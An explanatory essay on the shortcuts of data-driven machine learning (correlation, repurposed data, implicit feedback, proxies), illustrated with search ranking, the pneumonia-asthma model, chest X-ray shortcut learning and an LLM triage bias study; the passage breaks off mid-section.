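# Proxies, Implicit Feedback and Repurposed Data in Machine Learning: How the Shortcuts Work and Where They Fail

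## What shortcuts does data-driven machine learning take?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples, whereas older software followed instructions written by a programmer. Search engines, spam filters, translation services, recommendation feeds and chatbots all depend on it. The developers of most such systems took the same three shortcuts. They let the program use statistical correlations without a model of what causes what, trained it on data that people had already produced for some other purpose, and had it pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks, in place of their real goal, such as user satisfaction. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2019), who named these "shortcuts" in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that they made present-day AI affordable but also produced many of its problems, including biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

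### How a program learns from examples

A search engine has to rank the thousands of pages that contain the words in a query. A program can learn to do this from a dataset like the one Microsoft (2010) released from its Bing search engine. Each row pairs one query with one web page and holds 136 numbers that describe the pair, such as how many of the query's words appear in the page's title, how many other pages link to the page, and how long its address is. These numbers are the inputs, or features. The row also holds a label, which is the recorded value that the model has to learn to predict. Here the label is a relevance grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant).

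Microsoft prints two sample rows for the same query. The page graded 0 has three of the query's words in its body and two in its title. The page graded 2 also has three in its body but none in its title, and it has three in the text of links pointing to it. A programmer writing rules by hand might well have ranked the page with the matching title first.

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃₆x₁₃₆, and the engine then sorts the pages by s. Training starts from arbitrary weights and shifts them little by little to bring s closer to the label y, for instance by reducing the average of (s − y)² over all the training rows. If pages with matching link text tend to have high grades, the weight on that input goes up, so no programmer has to specify that link text matters.

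Developers also want a score for the whole list of results, because the order can be good even when the grades of individual pages are slightly off. A common choice is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), for which Microsoft supplies a script. In its usual form, a page with grade y in position i adds (2ʸ − 1)/log₂(i + 1) points to the total, so a perfectly relevant page adds 15 points in first place and about 9.5 in second. Dividing the total by the highest total that any order could reach gives a score between 0 and 1.

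A model with enough weights could do well on its training rows by memorising them, so developers hold some rows back. Microsoft's scheme splits the queries into five parts: three for training, one for tuning the settings of the learning method, and one for calculating the final score on queries that weren't used in training or tuning. This test doesn't check the labels. A model that accurately predicts bad grades gets a high score, because the grades in the test set have the same fault.

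The developers want the engine to promote pages that are useful to the person who typed the query. That usefulness is the target, but the data doesn't record it. The developers therefore use the grade as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the target's place.

### From rules to correlations

According to Cristianini, the founders of AI expected to discover the principles behind vision or language before building machines on them, much as space engineers start from the laws of physics. A translation program, for example, would be based on an understanding of how people produce sentences. Decades of this work did not produce a usable translation or vision system.

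*To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023), a shorter retelling for general readers, dates the crisis to the late 1980s and gives Fredrick Jelinek of IBM most of the credit for resolving it. Jelinek worked on statistical language models, which guess the next word from patterns in text and contain no grammar that a linguist would recognise. "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up," Jelinek joked in the early 1990s. This way of thinking spread well beyond language. In the lecture slides *AI Bias from the Wild*, Cristianini imagines proposing a face recognition system to a supervisor in 1994, when the advice would have been to find a model of the properties of faces and implement it. Cristianini now tells a student who makes the same proposal to find ten million faces and train a neural network.

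The ranking model above has a weight for link text but no explanation of why link text is correlated with relevance, and it will keep using that weight even if the correlation disappears.

Search engines moved from hand-designed formulas to learned models slowly and only partly. Notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit from the antitrust case against Google, describe the company's traditional ranking as similar to Okapi BM25, a hand-designed formula that scores a page mainly by how often the query's words occur in it. Google added learned models later. According to a second exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), almost every ranking signal at Google is still "hand-crafted" so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. For most signals, though,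 engineers do this by fitting a regression to page content, users' clicks and human raters' grades, so these signals also rely largely on correlation, under an engineer's supervision.

### Examples that people had already made

Developers who gave up on writing rules no longer had to understand the task, but they had to find examples of it instead. Cristianini points out that this was not guaranteed to be less expensive, since drug companies pay heavily for good trial data.

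In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argue that machine learning had its biggest successes with language in speech recognition and translation because the training data already existed. Both tasks are much harder than sorting documents by topic, where the answer amounts to a few bits of information per document. But the European Union and news agencies translate every day because they need the translations, and broadcasters caption speech for their viewers, so there was already a huge stock of matched inputs and outputs "in the wild". Hardly anyone outside linguistics needs a sentence with its nouns and verbs marked, so training data for that task require skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

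The paper also argues that more data can be better than cleaner data. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text, holds one million words with hand-corrected grammatical tags. In 2006 Google released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, which had no tags and were full of misspellings and broken sentences. Halevy and colleagues judged that the millionfold gain in size outweighed these flaws. Translation systems at the time were mostly large tables of memorised phrases and their translations, with general rules only where rules worked better, as with dates and numbers. As an example of what the opposite approach costs, they cite Project Halo, which spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook as formal knowledge that a machine could reason with.

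This is a convincing explanation of which tasks machine learning handled first, but it is less useful where examples are scarce, as readers noticed at once. In the discussion under *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a post about the paper on the blog The Noisy Channel, one commenter objected that for every much-photographed landmark there are millions of places with only a couple of photographs. Norvig answered that the photo-editing program did not need pictures of the same street, because it generalised from other streets. Norvig's own version of the thesis was the modest one that if hundreds of millions of people are generating data of some kind, it is probably better to use that data, noise included, than to have a few researchers try to make perfect data. Norvig also rejected the much stronger claim, made by Chris Anderson in a *Wired* article, that "correlation is enough" and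 science can do without models. Cristianini's essay quotes Anderson and the Google paper side by side as evidence of one mindset, which is a little unfair to the paper because it makes no claim about causation.

Repurposed data, or data from the wild, are data that people first created or collected for a purpose other than training the model in question. Whether data count as repurposed therefore depends on the model. Bing's relevance grades, for example, came from Microsoft's own labelling and became repurposed data when the company retired them and passed them to outside researchers.

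### Feedback without asking

Some repurposed data already include labels. In machine translation, the label for a French document is its existing English translation. A language model of the kind used in chatbots learns to predict the next word in a text, and the label is the word the writer used. A log of search queries lacks such labels because it records what people searched for but not which page would have served them.

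Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user deliberately gives the system, such as a rating or a thumbs-up. Developers can ask for it, but many people will not take the trouble to give it. Developers can avoid asking by using implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system records while the user pursues some other aim and then treats as a judgement. In 1996, one search engine was already logging which results its users followed so that it would not have to question them, and Amazon's "people who bought this also bought" used purchases in the same way. The practice is now pervasive in search. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) found that Google uses user data at every stage, from crawling the web to ranking the results.

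*Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines* quotes an internal Google document that connects this practice to the missing model of language. According to the document, Google observes how people react to pages, and relies most heavily on clicks, to "work around our inability to understand documents".

Using behavior as feedback assumes that what people do reveals what they want. Cristianini objects that it may equally reveal a weakness for something they cannot resist and would not endorse on reflection, and that a click looks the same in both cases.

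The order from correlation to wild data to implicit feedback is more logical than historical, since the click-logging engine came thirteen years before the Google paper. Still, each shortcut addresses a problem that the previous one leaves unsolved. By the 2010s a developer could combine simple algorithms with free online data and annotations that users supplied without knowing it. Cristianini calls the result "a nearly free passage" to AI.

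### Ethical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut in writing software ships it sooner but has to rework it later, and the changes get harder the longer it waits. Cristianini defines ethical debt as a similar debt in which the future cost comes from having to deal with ethical problems, such as the harms that a system imposes on its users. Economists would call those harms externalities, costs that fall on people with no control over their creation. The analogy with software is imperfect because technical debt mostly burdens the team that took the shortcut, whereas a biased screening program harms job applicants who had no part in that choice.

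Cristianini links particular shortcuts to the problems they cause later. A program that learns the meanings of words from everyday text also absorbs the prejudices in that text. A model that consists of correlations can't provide the reasons for refusing someone a loan. *Intellectual Debt* describes a related shortcut, in which people use what works before they know why it works. Aspirin, for example, was used for a century before anyone could explain how it worked.

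The essay does not conclude that the field should have avoided these shortcuts. Cristianini writes that without statistical learning, programmers would still be struggling to write rules that tell a cat from a dog. Without repurposed data, they would have had to buy large datasets before knowing whether the data would help. Without implicit feedback, they would have depended on users who are often unsure what they need and tend to resist being asked. AIhub's summary of the essay, *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020), is slightly more careful, conceding that much of the progress was out of reach at the time without the shortcuts.

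This counterfactual is strong for correlation, because researchers had tried the alternative for decades with considerable funding. It is weaker for implicit feedback, because Bing and Google both used human relevance grades as well as clicks. A search engine without click data would probably have been worse and more expensive, but it would have existed. The repayment that Cristianini has in mind could therefore still be possible, domain by domain and with some loss of performance.

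### Two senses of "shortcut", two senses of "proxy"

Researchers also use "shortcut" for a rule a model learns that works on data like its training data but fails on other data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had relied on position rather than shape.

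Shortcut learning is a trained model's reliance on a spurious correlation, which is an association that holds in the training data but not for the reason the task requires, so it can vanish or reverse in use. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition. Cristianini's shortcuts are decisions that people make, and either kind of shortcut can occur without the other. Developers who settle for correlation expose themselves to shortcut learning, but Geirhos and colleagues made their stars and moons specially for the experiment, with correct labels, and the network still went wrong. An ordinary held-out test could not have caught the error because the held-out pictures had the same layout.

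"Proxy" is ambiguous in a similar way, as Microsoft's ranking data illustrate. Input number 134 counts how often users clicked on the page for that query. The model can use this input as one piece of evidence when it predicts the grade. A developer without any grades could instead train the model to predict the click count. Clicks would then stand in for relevance, and any fault in them would become a fault in the engine's objective.

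In debates about fairness, "proxy" usually means a proxy feature, an input that carries information about an attribute missing from the data. A postcode, for example, can reveal ethnicity. Deleting the postcode and correcting a bad label address separate problems, so neither fix replaces the other.

Explicit judgements can be proxies too. Relevance grades usually come from hired raters, who judge carefully but did not have the searcher's question themselves. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who types a query only to reach a particular website. A rater who doesn't recognise this gives the site no credit, and collecting more grades from raters with the same misunderstanding repeats the error. Google tries to prevent such mistakes with more than 170 pages of guidelines. Thomas and colleagues,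 all at Microsoft, chose a large language model and its instructions by how well they agreed with careful feedback from real searchers, then used the model to do the grading. Its labels matched those searchers' judgements better than the labels of any group of human raters in the study. But small rewordings of the instructions changed the results unpredictably, so the method still needs a set of judgements from real searchers.

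## When is correlation enough, and when does it mislead?

Correlation is enough for forecasting what happens if everyone carries on as before. It can mislead when someone acts on the forecast, because the action may change the outcome. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where they observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if somebody sets X, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

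These probabilities can differ greatly. When other sites link to a page with the words of a query, the page tends to be relevant, so P(relevant | link text) is high and a search engine can rank by it. If the owner of a useless page pays a hundred sites to link to it in those words, the page gains the link text but is still useless, so P(relevant | do(link text)) is no higher than P(relevant).

### Umbrellas and rain dances

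*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is. An official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Economists had concentrated on questions like the official's, but the paper argues that many policy decisions are more like the umbrella decision.

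The argument starts from a payoff π that depends on the action X₀ and the outcome Y. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action for a given outcome Y. An umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and little in sunshine, so estimating this term requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so for them this factor is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance doesn't directly keep anyone dry, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and its value depends only on whether it brings rain. For the umbrella decision, a forecaster can use any input that improves the forecast, such as a falling barometer, even though barometers don't cause rain.

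The paper's real example is hip and knee replacement, which costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from. Of 98,090 American Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later, too soon to get much benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died in that period. The researchers then simulated giving those operations to eligible patients of average or lower risk instead. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

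Correlation is enough here only if the operation has little effect on who dies. The researchers left out deaths in the first month partly because surgical complications could have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain from surgery. Those patients did not have noticeably more doctor's visits or injections for joint pain than others, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence.

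In *End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008) made the much bolder claim, which Norvig rejected, that correlation is enough even for science. He argued from the success of Google, which ranks pages by incoming links without any "semantic or causal analysis" and matches ads to pages without assumptions about the ads or the pages.

Anderson's examples are mostly umbrella problems. Google has to predict which page will suit a searcher and which advertisement a reader will click. The essay's scientific example is the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and inferred new species from sequences that matched nothing on record. Correlation works well there because the task is detection. But many scientific questions are about the effect of an intervention, such as a new drug. Even in advertising, a company that wants to know whether its advertisements are worth buying has to estimate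 how many customers would have bought the product anyway. More data of the same kind won't answer such questions, because a billion records of what people did may give a very precise estimate of P(Y | X) and still leave P(Y | do(X)) unknown.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They used data on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, which a company had collected mainly to compare the hospitals' death rates. The models used 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. All eight did well on 4,352 held-out patients. Among the 30% of patients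 that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, compared with 11% of all patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's models, built with a method that produces readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average.

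An example with invented numbers shows how this could kill people. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. The asthmatics get intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. Of the other patients, 11% die. A model that knows only whether a patient has asthma will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else, and both predictions match the actual death rates. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 1,000 asthmatics go without intensive care, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

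The model estimated P(death | asthma), which is 5%. The hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(home)), the risk of death if it sent patients with asthma home, which is 20%. The "do" applies to home care and not to asthma because the hospital decides only where to treat patients.

The real data could not have supplied the second number, because they contained only hospital inpatients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for estimating the effect of a decision from past records. One is overlap, meaning every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each option. Without it, an analyst has to bring in knowledge from elsewhere or run an experiment. Cooper and colleagues did want researchers to validate the predictions before anyone relied on them, preferably in randomised trials.

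For the planned clinical trial, the researchers chose logistic regression, which gives each input a visible weight. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could set that weight to zero or make it positive. They knew ways to remove the pattern from the neural networks too, and the networks were more accurate, but they rejected them because they worried about patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as safe to send home.

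Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the same patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. Their explanation of the asthma pattern relies on background clinical knowledge, and they gave no figures on how many asthmatics went to intensive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that asthmatics often seek medical help sooner. None of the 46 inputs records the treatment a patient received, so the models could not separate these explanations.

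Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer that only forecasts deaths under existing care can rely on the correlation, because asthmatics do die less often under that care.

### What happens to accuracy when doctors use the model

Monitoring would reveal such a mistake, but only after the deaths had occurred. A common measure of a risk model is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the invented hospital, the AUC falls from about 0.53 to 0.46 after the policy changes, because the supposedly safe group now dies most often.

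In other cases the AUC rises while patients are harmed. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict survival from tumour growth, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the survival gap between the groups and raises the AUC.

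A good policy can have the opposite effect. If nobody received a drug before, and doctors now give it to the patients at highest risk, many of those patients survive and the model's AUC falls. A fall in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved these results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. They also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and was useless for their decisions.

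The alternative is to estimate how much each person would benefit from the intervention. In the invented hospital, intensive care prevents 15 deaths per 100 asthmatics, and that estimate should guide their treatment. Liu and colleagues report that institutions more often use plain risk models, which are trained on past outcomes without accounting for past decisions. These models can also go wrong when an intervention is introduced after training. If a court starts offering services that reduce rearrests, a model trained earlier will overestimate the risk of releasing people, which legal researchers call a "zombie prediction". Choosing people by risk can still be right if an institution wants to help the worst-off first, even where others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues want institutions to make that value judgment openly.

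### Spurious correlations

The asthma pattern came from treatment that the models couldn't see. Models can also go wrong on tasks that involve no treatment, such as naming the bird in a photograph. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this problem, formally defines a spurious correlation. The task is to predict a target, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", from input features. The people who set the task consider only some of those features relevant, such as the shape of the bird's bill. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is.

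On this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on what people want. The water in the background is irrelevant if they want to classify birds by their looks, but it becomes relevant, and the bill irrelevant, if they want to classify them by habitat.

The definition fits the asthma case badly, because doctors would count asthma as relevant to the risk of pneumonia. Asthma belonged in the models, but they gave it the wrong sign. The looser definition used so far covers both cases, because it requires only that the correlation hold for the reason the task requires.

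The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that the sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfect random sample of the world's birds would link them to watery backgrounds. But if every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the link between waterbirds and signatures comes entirely from how the pictures were collected. Chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease are a medical example of the second kind.

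Held-out data from the same source can't reveal either problem. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a collection appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model that uses only the background classifies about 95% of the training pictures correctly, and it does equally well on the held-out pictures because they come from the same collection. It misclassifies every waterbird on land, but these are too rare to lower its average accuracy much. A model that relies only on the signature scores 100% on both sets.

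Testing on new pictures from other photographers would reveal a model's reliance on the signature, but would do little to reveal its reliance on the background, because most waterbirds in the new pictures would also be on water. To find that problem, the tester has to look for waterbirds on land, and so must already suspect it. The asthma problem is even harder to detect, because new patients from other hospitals would show the same pattern if those hospitals also sent asthmatics to intensive care.

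Models rely on spurious correlations because they are trained only to reduce the average error, and they can use any input that helps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two further reasons. When a model classifies birds in photos, the background may be easier to learn than the bird, and it may also be the more reliable clue in the training set, for instance if many of the birds are blurred.

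Bigger models are not obviously safer. The survey reports that models with more weights than they need are more prone to shortcut learning, because they can rely on the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. This older finding doesn't settle whether the same is true of today's large language models, which learn from far more varied data. A bigger model may fit P(Y | X) more closely, but that can't solve the asthma problem, because P(death | asthma) really is low in the data. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on the pneumonia patients, and the most accurate one contained the asthma pattern.

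### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

Suppose a lender's records show that 30% of borrowers in group A defaulted, compared with 10% in group B. The lender deletes group membership from the data and trains a model on postcodes. In the north of the city 90% of borrowers belong to group A, and in the south 10% do. For simplicity, assume that postcode makes no difference to defaults within a group. The model will predict a default rate of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28% for the north and 12% for the south. Even without group membership in the data, most of the 20-point gap between the groups remains as a 16-point gap between postcodes.

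In general, a model that predicts Y from inputs X without the group A computes

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

so its prediction is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely each group is given the remaining inputs. If the lender adds first names and shopping records, those weights move towards 0 and 1 and the gap grows back towards 20 points. The model never has to name the group for this to happen.

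Researchers call it redundant encoding when several inputs carry the same information about a person's group, so deleting one column leaves that information in the others. These inputs are called proxy features. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) follows the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst in listing proxies as a separate route to unintended discrimination, alongside biased labels and biased samples.

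Deleting every input that correlates with race or sex would leave very little to predict from. It would also forbid harmless uses of data. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the example of a shop that knows what its customers buy. The American chain Target had caused an outcry in 2012 by inferring from purchases which customers were pregnant. A shop that sends baby advertisements to people who buy certain products uses pregnancy indirectly, even if it never records who is pregnant. Another shop with the same purchase records could make the same inference, but if it bases its advertisements only on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, it doesn't use pregnancy at all.

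The paper's definition therefore has two conditions. A program uses a proxy for a protected attribute if the result of some intermediate step in its computation is strongly associated with the attribute and also has a causal influence on the program's output. Association and influence are each measured from 0 to 1, and an auditor sets a threshold for each, ε for association and δ for influence. Causal influence is much easier to measure here than in a hospital, because the auditor can change the intermediate result and run the program again.

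A shop that targets pregnant customers with baby advertisements could try to hide the practice by also sending them to people who aren't pregnant but hardly ever look at its mailings. Across all customers, pregnancy would then no longer be associated with receiving the advertisements. An auditor who looked only at which customers received the advertisements could miss the practice, but one who read the program could find the step that picks out pregnant customers. Datta and colleagues proved that no satisfactory definition of proxy use could rest on input-output behaviour alone. In a simulated financial service, their method found more proxy uses than deleting the inputs associated with the protected attribute did.

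A person still has to judge whether each use is acceptable. Income may reveal something about a borrower's health, for example, but a lender has a good reason to consider it. The method also requires access to the program and the operator's cooperation. The researchers tried it on decision trees, random forests and linear models, whose steps are fairly easy to separate. A large language model is much harder to take apart in this way.

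### A test of language-model triage

An auditor can still change a language model's input and see how the output responds. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) did this with GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old OpenAI model. The model graded patients from 220 real hospital visits on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and is used by most American emergency departments.

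Zhang chose 32 facts that should not directly affect the grade, such as insurance, housing and how the patient reached the hospital. For each fact, Zhang had ChatGPT draft one sentence likely to make the patient seem less urgent and one likely to make the patient seem more urgent, then reviewed and refined the drafts. The model graded every patient without an added sentence and then with each version. The symptoms and vital signs stayed the same, so any consistent shift in the grade came from the added sentence.

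The difference in grades between the two versions was statistically significant for three quarters of the 32 facts. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, so this is strong evidence that the model responded to the sentences. Some facts moved the grade in the same direction under both versions. Zhang concludes that the model reacted to certain words without understanding them, but it may also have taken the mere mention of a topic as a sign that the topic mattered.

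Some of these shifts may not have been mistakes. The facts included daily smoking and a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, and a nurse might reasonably want to know about either. The paired sentences also differed in more than one way. For example, one patient came by private car "after recognizing his symptoms promptly", while the other came by ambulance after delays in finding transport.

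The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to have come by ambulance. Zhang infers that the model could give White patients priority over equally sick Black patients. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it directly. The prompt also included each patient's race and sex, so the experiment did not test what happens when a developer deletes them. Ambulance arrival may well be a useful sign of urgency too. If so, a hospital would have to decide whether to keep an input that improves grading on average but favours one group.

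## What goes wrong when data made for one purpose trains a model for another?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill for care. A model trained on those records may learn how the hospital works as well as how ill its patients are, as happened when aggressive treatment of asthmatics made asthma look protective. Search logs and web pages also reflect their original purpose. Problems can come from who is in the data, what people recorded and why, what they left out, how they defined categories, or how the source later changed.

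### Who gets into the data

Researchers who reuse medical records often drop patients with too little data to analyse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the effect on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients' health from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). Patients in grade 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in grade 1. A study that admits only people with, say, at least ten days of results will therefore consist mostly of sick people, and a model trained on it will have little data on anyone else.

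When OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, it had to decide which web pages to train on. Much of the web is gibberish, and paying people to sort it would have been expensive. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used votes on Reddit, a forum where people post links and vote on each other's posts. OpenAI collected the pages behind every link that had earned at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, which gave it 45 million links and, after cleaning, about eight million documents. The voters were sorting posts for one another, and Radford and colleagues acknowledged that a vote might only mean that a link was funny. The voters also weren't typical of the public. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30.

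Those votes later influenced other models. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled the Reddit selection, Wikipedia or books. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Cristianini calls this kind of sequence, in which one dataset shapes the next, a "data supply chain".

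Reddit votes are still useful for choosing training text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a public competition in selecting such text, compared many filters. The best one was trained partly on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and models trained on the text it selected did better on standard tests. Those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not whose writing the filter discards.

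### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Selection does more damage when developers merge sources that include different kinds of people. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Most of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and 34.2% of all the hospital's images were labelled as pneumonia. The rate was 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network that supplied only outpatients.

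A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstates how well the network detects pneumonia even within the two sources, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because it could rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets an AUC of 0.861 without using the X-rays.

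The network had no label for the hospital, but the images contained enough information to identify it. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, although most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

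Zech and colleagues then built artificial datasets in which they varied the pneumonia rate at each source. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the most convincing part of the study, because only the rates changed. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since just 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Networks trained on a single source also did about as well in Indiana as on images from that source, so a change of hospital isn't always harmful. Problems can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. The wards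 also had a higher pneumonia rate, so a network could use the scanner differences to predict pneumonia.

When COVID-19 arrived, researchers trying to detect it on X-rays had few positive images, so they took them from wherever they could. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues used. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, to predict the label.

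Networks trained on this collection did well on held-out images from it, but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to find out what the networks relied on. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

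The researchers had expected networks to do better when trained on a second collection, in which both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain. Those networks also did badly on outside images, perhaps because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times. The researchers also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss the fault, for instance if technicians there position patients with COVID-19 in the same distinctive way.

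Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the first wave of machine-learning models for COVID-19, including some for CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, examined 62 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. About half of the 62 studies included no test on outside data, according to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*. Some relied on what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", public collections that had absorbed images from one another. The same X-ray can then appear in both the training and test sets, which inflates a model's test score if it has memorized the image.

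Later work suggests that the problem persisted. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* (2023) cites a review of more than 100 COVID-19 X-ray datasets. Only nine met the criteria for a proper assessment of bias, and the most used datasets were not among them. The paper criticises monkeypox image collections on similar grounds.

### What people record, and why

A blood test has a result and a time, and the time depends on why someone ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined which of the two better predicted a patient's survival. They used records of 272 kinds of test from 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year, and checked who was still alive three years later.

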